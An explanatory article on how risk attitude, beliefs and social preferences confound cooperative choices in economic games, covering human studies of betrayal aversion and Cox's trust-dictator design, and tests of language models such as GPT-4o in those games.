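# Separating risk attitude, beliefs and social motives in the cooperative behavior of AI agents

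## How one cooperative choice can have several causes

Behavioral economists study how people decide by having them play simple games for real money. A recurring difficulty is that the same cooperative act can have different causes. A person who hands money to a stranger, hoping to get more back, may like taking chances, expect strangers to be honest, or be glad for the stranger to have the money. Researchers now use the same games to study language models, the AI systems that produce text and increasingly act for people in negotiations, purchases and shared projects. The same difficulty arises with these systems, and their cooperation may also come from a fixed habit, caused by training or the wording of the task, that does not depend on the payoffs.

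### Four standard games

In the trust game, a first player, the trustor, holds some money and may send any part of it to an anonymous second player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee then decides how much to send back. If both players care only about money, the trustee returns nothing, and the trustor foresees this and sends nothing. Most people don't play this way. Schechter (2005), in *Traditional Trust Measurement and the Risk Confound*, recounts that in the original American experiment only two of 32 trustors sent nothing, and only six of the 30 trustees who received money kept all of it. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, later pooled 162 replications of the game with more than 23,000 participants.

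In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other receives whatever is left. The receiver has no move and cannot reward or punish the first player, so giving carries no risk.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each player might get 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

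The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Suppose four players each have 20 units and can put any amount into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 40. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 50 and the others end with 30.

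### The worked example

In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) used a trust game in which each player has two options. If the trustor keeps its money, both players get 10 points. If it trusts the trustee, the trustee can either honor that trust, which gives both players 15, or betray it, which gives the trustor 8 and the trustee 22.

Let *p* be the probability that the trustee honors trust. A trustor that cares only about its own average payoff should trust when

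15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) ≥ 10, which gives *p* ≥ 2/7, or about 0.29.

The threshold is low because the trustor can gain 5 points but lose only 2. Bohnet and colleagues call an agent's own threshold its minimum acceptable probability.

Now suppose the trustor dislikes risk. **Risk attitude** is how far an agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff when the odds are known. Economists usually describe it with a utility function, which converts an amount of money into the value the agent places on it. A common choice is constant relative risk aversion, *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*), with *u*(*x*) = ln *x* when *r* = 1. At *r* = 0 the agent is risk-neutral, and a higher *r* makes low payoffs weigh more heavily. The condition for trusting becomes

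*p* ≥ [*u*(10) − *u*(8)] / [*u*(15) − *u*(8)].

The lowest chance of winning at which an agent accepts the bet is about 0.35 for *r* = 1, 0.43 for *r* = 2 and 0.50 for *r* = 3. A fairly cautious agent (*r* = 3) therefore needs an even chance of winning, while a risk-neutral agent would accept the same bet at less than one in three.

Whichever of these thresholds the trustor has, its choice also depends on its **belief**, the probability it gives to each thing its partner might do. An agent with a threshold of 0.43 trusts if it thinks 60% of trustees are honest and keeps its money if it thinks 40% are. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell what the agent's belief or threshold is.

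The last ingredient is **social preference**, the weight an agent gives to what others receive, or to how an outcome came about. Take a risk-neutral trustor that counts each point its partner gets as worth *a* points of its own. Keeping is now worth 10 + 10*a*, honored trust 15 + 15*a*, and betrayed trust 8 + 22*a*. Setting the average value of trusting equal to the value of keeping gives

*p* ≥ (2 − 12*a*) / (7 − 7*a*).

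At *a* = 0.1 the threshold drops to 0.13. At *a* = 1/6 it reaches zero, because the trustor loses 2 points from betrayal while the trustee gains 12, and one sixth of 12 exactly offsets the loss. Such an agent is willing to send its money even to a partner it knows to be dishonest, so "trust" doesn't describe its behavior well.

Concern for others can also raise the threshold. An agent that dislikes ending up with less than its partner might subtract a fraction *e* of the 14-point gap from its payoff when its partner betrays it. Its threshold is then (2 + 14*e*)/(7 + 14*e*), or 0.43 at *e* = 1/8. Betrayal aversion, an extra reluctance to take a risk when a person rather than chance may cause the loss, also raises the threshold.

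### One choice and three unknowns

Fehr (2009), in *On the Economics and Biology of Trust*, imagines two people in this game. A puts the chance of honest treatment at 0.3 and sends the money, while B puts it at 0.4 and keeps it. They can both be choosing correctly, because the threshold for sending is 0.29 if A is selfish and risk-neutral, and 0.43 if B is selfish with *r* = 2. Fehr concludes that trust is best defined as an act, since A is the one who accepts being vulnerable. Schechter defines it as a belief, which makes B the more trusting. They differ only on what the word "trust" should mean, and both accept that the money sent reflects beliefs and risk attitude together.

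Quite different agents can also make the same choice. A selfish, risk-neutral trustor that gives its partner a 30% chance of being honest hands over the money. So does a very cautious one (*r* = 3) that puts the chance at 55%, and so does a mildly altruistic one (*a* = 0.1) that puts it at only 15%. A table of results would record the same choice for all three.

Knowing an agent's exact threshold would rule out some explanations but still leave more than one. The selfish agent with *r* = 2 and the risk-neutral agent that dislikes falling behind (*e* = 1/8) both have a threshold of exactly 3/7. Causes can also cancel out. An agent with a risk aversion of 2, applied to its own payoff plus one-sixteenth of its partner's, has a threshold of exactly 2/7. A selfish, risk-neutral agent has the same threshold, so this game alone can't distinguish the two.

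A single decision to trust cannot identify its cause, because identification means showing that the data fit one explanation and rule out its rivals. The decision shows only that the agent's belief is at least as high as a threshold, which itself depends on risk attitude and social preference. That gives the researcher one inequality with three unknowns, which is too little to determine any of them. Each of the three is a confound for the other two, because it can produce the same behavior and a researcher can mistake it for the cause under study.

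Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, made the general case with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski combined two sets of preferences (one purely selfish, one strongly fair) with three sets of beliefs about which offers responders would accept, to get six types of proposer. Four of the six offer exactly half, but two of those four are selfish and do so only because they fear the responder would refuse anything less.

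Economists have usually avoided this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which leaves only preferences to infer. Manski thinks this assumption is often very implausible, because people trying to work out the odds face the same obstacles as the economists who study them. He proposes asking people directly for their probabilities.

Another response is to collect more choices under different payoffs. This helps a lot, but changing the payoffs can change beliefs as well as incentives. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) reports experiments on one-shot games in which a bigger reward for defecting lowered cooperation both directly and by making players expect less cooperation from their opponents. The risk of being the only one to cooperate had no significant effect. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a survey of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with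 more than 3,500 participants, had found that an index of that same risk best predicted cooperation in one-shot games. Researchers still disagree about which feature of the payoffs drives the choice, despite decades of data from thousands of human subjects.

### Defaults

Everything so far assumes that the agent is weighing something, which is open to doubt when the agent is a language model. A **default** is behavior that stays nearly the same when the incentives change. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) use the word for near-constant contributions across levels of risk, and they stress that it describes a model's behavior, not its internal reasoning.

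Huynh and colleagues used a relative of the public goods game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses all remaining savings with a probability that the experimenters set from zero to one. A group maximizes its average payoff by contributing nothing when that probability is below one half and exactly 120 units when it is above. Human groups under the same rules had reached the target in half of their games when the probability was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1. Four of the five production models tested contributed about 20 units per player, an equal share of the target, at every probability above zero.

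That flat line looks like a default, but a sufficiently risk-averse agent might also pay its full share to avoid even a small chance of the catastrophe, which leaves a player with nothing. The zero-risk case is better evidence, because contributing then protects nobody and only costs the contributor money. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing in that case. The other four models, including Grok 4.20, paid between 18 and 37 units on average, which neither caution nor kindness explains.

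An earlier result shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a cooperative choice without such a test. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) compared the choices of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o in six trust games with those of 112 people from an earlier experiment. The games had the same structure as the worked example, and keeping always paid both players 30. The threshold column below shows the result of the selfish, risk-neutral formula for each game.

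| Honored trust | Betrayed trust | Threshold | People who trusted | GPT-4o runs that trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 70) | (20, 80) | 0.20 | 62% | 100% |
| (60, 60) | (20, 80) | 0.25 | 56% | 100% |
| (50, 50) | (20, 80) | 0.33 | 44% | 94% |
| (70, 70) | (10, 90) | 0.33 | 46% | 98% |
| (60, 60) | (10, 90) | 0.40 | 35% | 94% |
| (50, 50) | (10, 90) | 0.50 | 18% | 98% |

People trusted less as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o's choices barely changed. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may have been applying a fixed rule, roughly "cooperate when possible". The trustor's choices alone do not establish this, though it may well be right. When asked, GPT-4o put the chance of an honest trustee at between 0.60 and 0.66 on average. Every threshold in the table is below those estimates, so a selfish, risk-neutral agent with the same beliefs would also have trusted in all six games.

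GPT-4o's behavior as trustee counts against pure selfishness. It returned money in 86% to 100% of runs, and a trustee faces no gamble and has no reply to predict. This behavior fits both a rule of cooperating and a strong dislike of ending up with more than one's partner. The stated beliefs also support Manski's warning against assuming that expectations are correct. GPT-4o's average estimate of trustee honesty was 0.64, which was too high for the human trustees, who had returned money 33% of the time, and too low for GPT-4o itself, which did so 95% of the time.

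A refusal to cooperate can also have several causes. Lu and colleagues found that two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly ever cooperated and tended to expect little cooperation from others. Either selfishness or pessimism about the partner would produce that pattern.

### Why the cause matters

An agent's reason for trusting matters when circumstances change. In the worked example, four trustors all trust at the start, but for different reasons. The first is selfish and risk-neutral, and expects honesty with probability 0.40. The second is selfish and cautious (*r* = 2), and expects honesty with probability 0.60. The third is a risk-neutral altruist (*a* = 0.2) that expects honesty with probability 0.05. The fourth trusts by default. The table shows what each does after three separate changes, with everything else held fixed.

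| Trustor | The agent learns that 35% of trustees are honest | Betrayal now pays (2, 28) | The partner is a program that earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, risk-neutral | Trusts | Keeps | Trusts |
| Selfish, cautious | Keeps | Keeps | Trusts |
| Altruist | Trusts | Keeps | Keeps |
| Default | Trusts | Trusts | Trusts |

In the first column, the cautious agent stops trusting once it learns the real odds. It had trusted because it overestimated the chance that its partner was honest, and the real figure is below its threshold of 0.43. A company that had measured this agent's "cooperativeness" with partners the agent believed honest would not expect it to stop.

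The second column increases the loss from betrayal. The selfish, risk-neutral agent's threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.62, the cautious agent's to 0.92, and the altruist's from zero to 0.42. Of the four agents, only the default one still cooperates at these payoffs, giving money to strangers.

Multiplying every payoff by ten cannot distinguish an agent with constant relative risk aversion from one with a fixed rule, because the common factor cancels out of each formula and leaves all the thresholds unchanged. Lu and colleagues raised the hypothetical value of a point from $0.50 to as much as $5,000 and found that GPT-4o's results did not change, but either kind of agent would have produced that result.

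The third column replaces the partner with one that gains nothing, while keeping the agent's belief about the odds of a good return the same. The altruist had cooperated because it valued its partner's gain. Without that gain, it needs the same 2/7 chance of a good return as any selfish risk-neutral agent. It believes the chance is only 0.05, so it does not cooperate.

The success of real models can also depend on their partners. In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, nearly always by each contributing exactly 2 units a round, which left no margin if anyone contributed less. Qwen3-235B typically contributes its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. When it took one of the six places, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The five Gemini players mostly kept contributing their usual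 share, which had looked like successful cooperation when every partner did the same.

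## Replacing the partner with a lottery

The trustor in the worked example is betting on its partner's honesty. An experimenter can keep the payoffs the same but let a random draw, instead of the partner, decide the outcome. Risk attitude applies equally to both versions, so if people accept one more readily than the other, something else must explain the difference. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) tested this idea in an experiment, which Bohnet and colleagues repeated in five more countries.

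### Three versions of the same bet

In an ordinary lottery, unlike in a trust game, chance decides the outcome and nobody else's payoff depends on it. To separate these two differences, Bohnet and Zeckhauser used three games. In each, the first player can refuse the bet and take 10 points, in which case the second player, if there is one, also gets 10.

| Game | What decides the outcome of the bet | Possible payoffs |
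|---|---|---|
| Trust game | The second player | (15, 15) or (8, 22) |
| Risky dictator game | A random draw | (15, 15) or (8, 22) |
| Individual gamble | A random draw | 15 or 8, with no second player |

The experimenters asked each person for their minimum acceptable probability (**MAP**), the lowest probability of option 1 at which they would take the bet. A yes-or-no answer would have shown only whether this minimum was above or below the odds on offer. In the trust game, the MAP referred to the probability that the partner had chosen option 1, the honest one. In the other two games, it referred to the probability that the lottery would produce option 1. The instructions used neutral labels and did not mention trust.

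Each second player in the trust game committed in advance to option 1 or option 2, and the experimenters calculated the share, *q*, who chose option 1. A first player took the bet if their MAP was at or below *q* and received the sure 10 otherwise. For the two lottery games, the experimenters reused the *q* from the trust game. They sealed it in an envelope on the blackboard before anyone answered, and later drew from an urn with that share of winning balls.

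Under these rules a person gains nothing by misstating their threshold. Suppose their real threshold is 0.43. If they say 0.60 and *q* is 0.50, they get the sure 10 although they would have preferred the bet. If they say 0.20 and *q* is 0.30, they get a bet they would have refused.

The MAP also seems to remove beliefs from the problem. Someone who expects 20% of partners to be honest and someone who expects 80% should state the same threshold if they have the same preferences. The experimenters could then separate the remaining causes by subtraction:

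- Risk aversion is the MAP in the individual gamble minus 2/7, the threshold of a selfish, risk-neutral agent.
- Social preference is the MAP in the individual gamble minus the MAP in the risky dictator game. It is positive if people take the bet more readily when someone else is paid too.
- Betrayal aversion is the MAP in the trust game minus the MAP in the risky dictator game. These two games have the same payoffs for both players and differ only in what decides the outcome.

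### Results from six countries

Bohnet and colleagues combined the 145 participants of the original American study with 688 new ones. Each person played only one game, because people in pilot studies had anchored on whichever game they saw first. The average MAP was 0.45 in the individual gamble, 0.40 in the risky dictator game and 0.55 in the trust game.

| | Betrayal aversion | Social preference | Risk aversion |
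|---|---|---|---|
| All six countries | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Oman | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| United States | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Turkey | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Switzerland | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| China | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| Brazil | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Risk aversion was statistically significant in every country. Betrayal aversion was significant overall and in every country except Brazil and China, while social preference was not significant anywhere. The ranking of countries is less certain than the overall result because each country's figures come from only 21 to 49 first players per game. In every country, the average MAP in the trust game was higher than the share of second players who were honest, which ranged from 28% in Switzerland to 46% in Turkey.

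The small figure for social preference does not mean that people ignored the other player. The regression estimate is 0.045 with a standard error of 0.040, so the data fit anything from about −0.03 to 0.12. Two opposite motives can also cancel out, as Bohnet and colleagues point out. Consider a risk-neutral agent that counts each of its partner's points as a tenth of one of its own, and also subtracts a tenth of any gap by which it falls behind. Its threshold in the risky dictator game is

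(2 − 1.2 + 1.4) / (7 − 0.7 + 1.4) = 2.2/7.7 = 2/7,

which is also its threshold in the individual gamble. The method would give this agent a social preference of zero, although it has two of them.

### The size of the betrayal cost

The gap between two MAPs is a difference in probabilities. To turn it into a cost, Bohnet and colleagues set the value of the good outcome (15 points) to 1, the value of the bad outcome (8 points) to 0, and the value of the sure 10 to *s*, somewhere in between. In the risky dictator game, a bet with winning probability *p* is worth *p*, so the MAP is simply *s*. In the trust game, the bad outcome also carries a betrayal cost *b*, which makes it worth −*b*. A person is indifferent between the bet and the sure amount when

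MAP × 1 + (1 − MAP) × (−*b*) = *s*, which gives MAP = (*s* + *b*)/(1 + *b*).

Solving for *b* gives *b* = (MAP − *s*)/(1 − MAP). With the pooled averages of 0.55 for MAP and 0.40 for *s*, this is 0.15/0.45, or about 0.33. Being betrayed is thus worse for the trustor than losing the lottery, by about a third of the difference in value between winning and losing. If value rose evenly with points, that would be 2.3 points, and getting 8 points from a dishonest partner would be worth as much to the trustor as getting 5.7 from a lottery.

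This figure may understate the cost of betrayal, because some people may enjoy having their trust honored, which would make the good outcome worth more than 1 in the trust game. If that pleasure were worth 0.1, the same two averages would imply a betrayal cost of 0.46. The three games can't separate the pleasure from the cost.

The raw gap is a poor way to compare how much agents mind betrayal. For a given *b*, it equals *b*(1 − *s*)/(1 + *b*), which shrinks as *s* rises. Suppose two agents both have a betrayal cost of one third, but the first has a MAP of 0.29 in the risky dictator game and the second, which is more cautious, has a MAP of 0.60. The first agent's gap is 0.18 and the second's is 0.10. A researcher who compared the gaps would wrongly conclude that the second agent minds betrayal less.

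### Whether expectations affect the threshold

All of this depends on the claim that beliefs don't affect the MAP. First players in the trust game knew that *q* came from other people's choices, but in the lottery games they knew only that someone had fixed it beforehand. They may therefore have expected different odds in the two kinds of game, or felt more or less sure about them.

Uncertainty with unknown odds is called **ambiguity**, and many people dislike it more than a gamble with known odds. Bohnet and colleagues rejected the idea that this dislike affects people's MAPs, arguing that a rational person decides separately for each possible value of *q* whether the bet is worth taking. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, reply that most people don't reason this way. People choose their MAP before they learn *q*, and probably think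 about their overall chances of ending up with 15, 10 or 8 points. If so, a dislike of ambiguity will influence their answer.

They demonstrate this with an imaginary person who has no betrayal aversion and has a threshold of 0.25 when the odds are known. In the trust game, this person puts half of the probability on *q* being 0.29 and spreads the other half evenly over every value from 0 to 1. In the risky dictator game, the person treats all values as equally likely.

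In the trust game, a MAP of 0.25 gives this person a 38% chance of 15 points, a 12% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 8. A MAP of 0.40 excludes the suspected value of 0.29, which changes the chances to 21%, 70% and 9%. Someone who takes unknown odds at face value still prefers 0.25. But people often treat unknown odds as closer to fifty-fifty than they believe them to be, and so give too little weight to outcomes that are likely but not certain. They therefore find it especially attractive to make the worst outcome very unlikely. Using typical values for this tendency, Li and colleagues calculate a best MAP of 0.40 in the trust game and 0.31 in the risky dictator game. Researchers would usually attribute that gap of 0.09 to betrayal aversion.

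The study used **matching probabilities** to measure attitudes to ambiguity directly. A person compares a bet that pays €15 if some uncertain event happens with a lottery that pays €15 with a known probability. The matching probability is the known probability at which the person likes both equally. If someone treats unknown odds like known ones, their matching probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. If they add up to only 0.9, the person is accepting a lower chance of winning to avoid the ambiguity.

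This still leaves the person's beliefs unknown, so Li and colleagues cancelled out their effect by using three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which happens. Whatever probabilities the person assigns to these events must add up to 1, so they average 1/3 for single events and 2/3 for pairs such as "A or B". If the average matching probabilities differ from these values, the difference must come from the person's attitude to ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion is 1 minus the sum of the average matching probabilities for single events and for pairs. Insensitivity, the tendency to treat all uncertain odds as similar, is 1 minus three times the difference between the average for pairs and the average for single events.

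The experiment divided 248 students in Rotterdam into three groups. The first group bet on the hidden letter on a card, the second on which of three snacks an anonymous partner would choose, and the third on which of three ways to divide money the partner would choose in a trust game.

| The students bet on | Ambiguity aversion | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A marked card | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| A partner's choice of snack | 0.01 | 0.20 |
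| A partner's choice in a trust game | −0.05 | 0.28 |

The last row shows no aversion, though it should show the most if people especially disliked depending on someone who might betray them. The difference between the trust game and the snacks was not significant. Insensitivity was highest in the trust game, so the students' bets there responded least to differences in how likely they thought each choice was.

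The critique's theoretical argument is stronger than its experiment. The example proves that a gap between MAPs can arise without betrayal aversion. But the experiment used side bets about the partner's behavior, and three of the six bets paid out when the partner was selfish. Someone who hates having their own trust betrayed might not mind winning €15 by betting that a stranger will be selfish.

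To test whether expectations change the MAP, Polipciuc and Strobel (2021) registered a study, *Testing the elicitation procedure of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, that varied what participants learned about the possible odds. They noted in advance that any effect would mean that part of what researchers had called betrayal aversion has another source. The results, in *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, show that people state lower MAPs when their prospects are worse.

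This finding doesn't show which way the original result is biased. If people expected worse odds from partners than from the lottery, they would have lowered their MAPs in the trust game, and the true betrayal aversion would be larger than 0.15. If they suspected the experimenters of rigging the lottery, the true value would be smaller. The effect is also the reverse of the one in Li and colleagues' example, where the game with the worse prospects had the higher MAP. In both lines of work, however, the MAP depends on beliefs, and independence from beliefs was its main advantage.

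### People who trust more than they gamble

An experimenter can avoid the problem by telling people the odds and asking for a simple decision. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) did this with 75 Cornell students and found the opposite of betrayal aversion. Each student had $5 to keep or hand to a partner, who would receive $20 and either return $10 or keep it all. The students also decided whether to bet the $5 on a draw from an urn, which would pay $10 or nothing. Some students learned that the chance of success was 46% with both the partner and the urn, and the others learned that it was 80%.

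| Chance of getting $10 | Trusted the partner | Bet on the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54% | 29% |
| 80% | 70% | 78% |

With a 46% chance of winning, the bet is worth $4.60 on average, less than the $5 the students already had, and most refused to bet on the urn. More than half still gave their money to a stranger at the same odds. The better odds sharply increased betting on the urn, but the increase in trust was not statistically significant.

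Fetchenhauer and Dunning explain this by "principled trustfulness", meaning that people feel uneasy about showing a particular person that they distrust them, even when both are anonymous. On this view, both sets of results can be right. People answering the MAP question name the terms on which they would enter a trust game, and they demand good terms because betrayal hurts. Once they have a partner and must answer yes or no, refusing feels like insulting that partner. In another of their experiments, over 60% of people trusted a partner whom the experimenters had already assigned, but only about 35% did so when they would get a partner only after handing over the money.

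A simpler explanation for the Cornell result is that students cared about the partner's payoff. Trusting the partner gave them $10 or $20, while choosing the urn gave nothing to anyone else. With a 46% chance of winning, a risk-neutral student who valued a dollar for the partner at only three cents of their own would have trusted the partner and refused the urn. The experiment had no risky dictator game to rule this out.

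Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite a separate study in which 57% of people trusted a partner, 25% bet on a coin flip, and 28% bet on a coin flip that also paid another person exactly what a trustee would have received. Paying the other person added only 3 percentage points, and letting that person decide added another 29. The odds differed slightly because trustors had to guess how honest their partners were, and their average guess was 53%, compared with the coin's 50%.

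*Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020) later reported two larger studies with 841 participants in total. The studies varied the payoffs and matched the perceived chances of winning in the trust game and the lottery, in both average and spread. Neither study found betrayal aversion, and people again risked their money more readily on a partner than on a lottery.

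### The case for betrayal aversion

Researchers who defend betrayal aversion have also tightened their controls. In a 2012 experiment, Aimone and Houser varied only whether trustors could find out if their own partner had betrayed them. People trusted more when they could not find out. Neither risk attitude nor expectations about honesty can easily explain this difference, because the chance of betrayal was the same in both conditions.

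Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, had the same 56 people play both the trust game and the risky dictator game. Participants knew that the odds in both games came from the same pool of trustees. Their average minimum acceptable probability (MAP) was 0.535 in the trust game and 0.494 in the risky dictator game, a gap of only 0.04. The MAP was higher in the trust game for 25 people, higher in the risky dictator game for 18, and the same in both for 13. A split of 25 to 18 could easily arise by chance. Everyone played the trust game first, which matters because Bohnet and colleagues had found that people anchor on the first game they see.

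Evidence about intentions supports the defenders more clearly. *Group identity and betrayal* (Polipciuc, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment by Butler and Miller in which trustors knew that their partners were unaware of the consequences of their own choices, and so couldn't cause a loss on purpose. Betrayal aversion disappeared or even reversed. If people simply disliked the ambiguity of human behavior, it should have remained, because the uncertainty still came from a human being. A brain-imaging study discussed in *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) also points to a real effect. With the partner's payoffs held constant, people trusted 63% of the time when a computer made the partner's decision and 49% when the partner made it.

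Polipciuc's own experiments had mixed results. In the lottery version, a computer drew at random from the decisions that real trustees had made, so participants in both versions had the same information about the odds. In the first round, the average MAP was 0.61 with a partner and 0.53 with the computer, a borderline significant difference. Seven months later, with students from the same year group, the averages were 0.58 and 0.62, and betrayal aversion no longer appeared. The task may be part of the problem. In the first round, only 65 of 173 first players answered the comprehension questions without a serious mistake, and Polipciuc had to exclude the rest.

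Polipciuc's review concludes that most studies find no important role for betrayal aversion when they give the partner and the lottery the same odds and tell participants so. The 0.15 from the six countries therefore probably overestimates how much betrayal aversion alone adds to the average person's threshold. Some people seem to avoid situations in which someone could deliberately let them down, but others prefer depending on a person to depending on chance, so the average varies with how many of each there are.

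Whether people prefer a partner or a lottery also seems to depend on the chance of success. At Cornell, people favored the partner when that chance was 46% and slightly favored the lottery when it was 80%. The high insensitivity that Li and colleagues measured implies the same pattern, and Polipciuc cites work by Engelmann and coauthors in which betrayal aversion mattered only when people expected partners to be very trustworthy. If so, a single number for betrayal aversion can't describe how people choose.

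### Running the comparison on a language model

For a language model, the comparison needs two prompts that are identical except for the source of the uncertainty. One could state that option 1 occurs if Person Y chose it, and the other that option 1 occurs if a computer draws it. The payoffs to both players, the labels and the final question should stay the same. The risky dictator prompt in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), for example, does not meet this standard, because it gives the odds of a chance outcome and then follows them with the question "Would you trust the other player?" A model that reacts to the word "trust" could treat both games alike for that reason alone, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it has no betrayal aversion.

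The odds also need to have the same origin in both prompts. Polipciuc's solution works here too, with the lottery drawing from a set of real trustee decisions and both prompts describing that set in the same words. If the prompts also state the odds, the model has no reason to expect more from one source than from the other. Leaving the odds out of both prompts would then separately test how the model handles ambiguity.

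Testing a model avoids some of the difficulties with human participants. A researcher can start a new conversation for every question, so the same model can play all three games without anchoring on the first. The researcher can also offer the bet at every chance from 0% to 100% in steps of 5, repeat each offer many times, and see where the model starts to accept, rather than rely on a stated MAP. Asking for the MAP is still worthwhile, because the human results differ so much between the two kinds of question.

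The individual gamble should come first, since it shows whether the model is weighing the odds. At a 0% chance of winning, taking the bet means getting 8 points instead of 10, and nobody else benefits. If a model takes it anyway, its choices don't reveal a threshold. If it also accepts every bet in the other two games, its measured betrayal aversion will be zero, whatever its actual attitude to betrayal.

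## Removing the partner's power to give anything back

In the lottery comparison, the payoffs stay the same but chance makes the partner's decision. Another control has a partner who receives whatever the trustor sends but can't return any of it, so the trustor can't be sending money in the hope of getting some back. The economist James Cox designed an experiment around this idea, and other researchers have since repeated it with people and with language models.

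### Cox's subtraction

Cox (2000), in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, assigned different people to three treatments:

- Treatment A is a trust game in which both players start with $10 and the experimenter triples whatever the first one sends.
- Treatment B is a dictator game with the same starting money and the same tripling.
- Treatment C takes away the first player's choice. The second players receive the same amounts as in treatment A, but they know that the first player did not decide to send the money.

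Cox attributes the difference between the amounts sent in A and in B to trust. The difference between the amounts returned in A and in C measures reciprocity, the wish to repay a kind act.

The first subtraction works because the two games have the same payoffs if nothing comes back. A person who sends *s* dollars then has 10 − *s*, and the partner has 10 + 3*s*. Someone who gives $3 as a dictator shows that they prefer the resulting division to the one that giving $6 would produce. If they send $6 in the trust game, they risk an outcome they like less, which is what Cox means by trust. A person who sends $3 in both games takes no such risk, because they would be content to get nothing back.

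Cox's first data showed no evidence of trust, because trustors sent $6.00 on average and dictators gave about as much, $5.81, or $6.14 if four people Cox had excluded are counted. His published 2004 study found a clear difference, with trustors sending $6.0 and dictators giving $3.6. According to EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, a teaching summary of that study, 13 of the 32 trustors sent all their money, and 19 of the 30 dictators gave something although they could get nothing back.

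The trustor result has held up with participants recruited online. In *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2020), trustors sent $0.62 of their $1 and dictators sent $0.36. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) also found that people sent less when the receiver could not return anything. Neither replication confirmed Cox's result on reciprocity, because second players returned about as much when the first player had had no choice as when the first player had chosen.

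### Expectation and kindness in the same person

Different people played each of Cox's games, so his subtraction compares only group averages. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, had the same people play both games. Their participants were 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States, and about half were trustors. The trustors also said how much they expected to get back, and made six choices between a gamble and a sure amount.

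On average, trustors sent 45 of their 100 units, while participants gave 24 in the dictator game with tripling. By Cox's method, slightly more than half of the average transfer was kindness. To see why some trustors sent more than others, Ashraf and colleagues tried to predict each transfer from different sets of information.

| Information used to predict the transfer | Share of variation explained |
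|---|---|
| Background, risk attitude and general attitude to trust | 15% |
| The same, plus dictator giving | 31% |
| The same, plus expected return | 58% |
| The same, plus both | 62% |

Adding expected return to a prediction that already includes dictator giving improves it by 31 percentage points, while adding dictator giving to one that already includes expected return improves it by only 4. Kindness can therefore make up half of the average transfer and still explain little of the differences among trustors. The 31-point figure may be too high, because people reported their expectations along with their decision and were not paid for accuracy. Some may have adjusted their forecast to justify what they sent.

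Of the 159 trustors who sent anything, only 36% expected to make a profit, and 38% expected to get back less than they had sent.

The data also cast doubt on subtraction as a measure of an individual's trust. Subtraction assumes that each unit a person gives as a dictator accounts for one unit of what they send in the trust game. With expectations held constant, an extra unit of dictator giving was associated with only 0.38 extra units sent. Random variation in people's answers could explain part of that shortfall, but 24 trustors sent less in the trust game than they gave as dictators, so subtraction would make their trust negative. The order of the games also mattered, as people who played the dictator games first sent 37 units as trustors, while those who played the trust game first sent 52.

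### GPT-4 sends almost as much when nothing can come back

The first broad application of these games to language models was *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues. They tested models from 2022 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, and the smaller open models Llama 2 and Vicuna. Each model played 53 personas that GPT-4 had invented, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background.

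The personas played six kinds of game: the trust game, the dictator game, a trust game with stated odds, the risky dictator game, a pair of lotteries and a repeated trust game. In the trust game, nearly all the models sent some money and no more than the $10 they had. Xie and colleagues took these transfers, together with the models' stated reasoning, as evidence that language models generally show trust.

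GPT-4 sent $6.9 on average in the trust game and $6.3 in the dictator game, so it sent about 91% as much when the partner could not give anything back. The table compares this with the human studies.

| Players | Trust game | Dictator game | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, Cox's first data | $6.00 | $5.81 | 97% |
| University students, Cox's 2004 study | $6.0 | $3.6 | 60% |
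| Students in three countries | 45 of 100 units | 24 of 100 units | 53% |
| Online workers | $0.62 of $1 | $0.36 of $1 | 58% |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | 91% |

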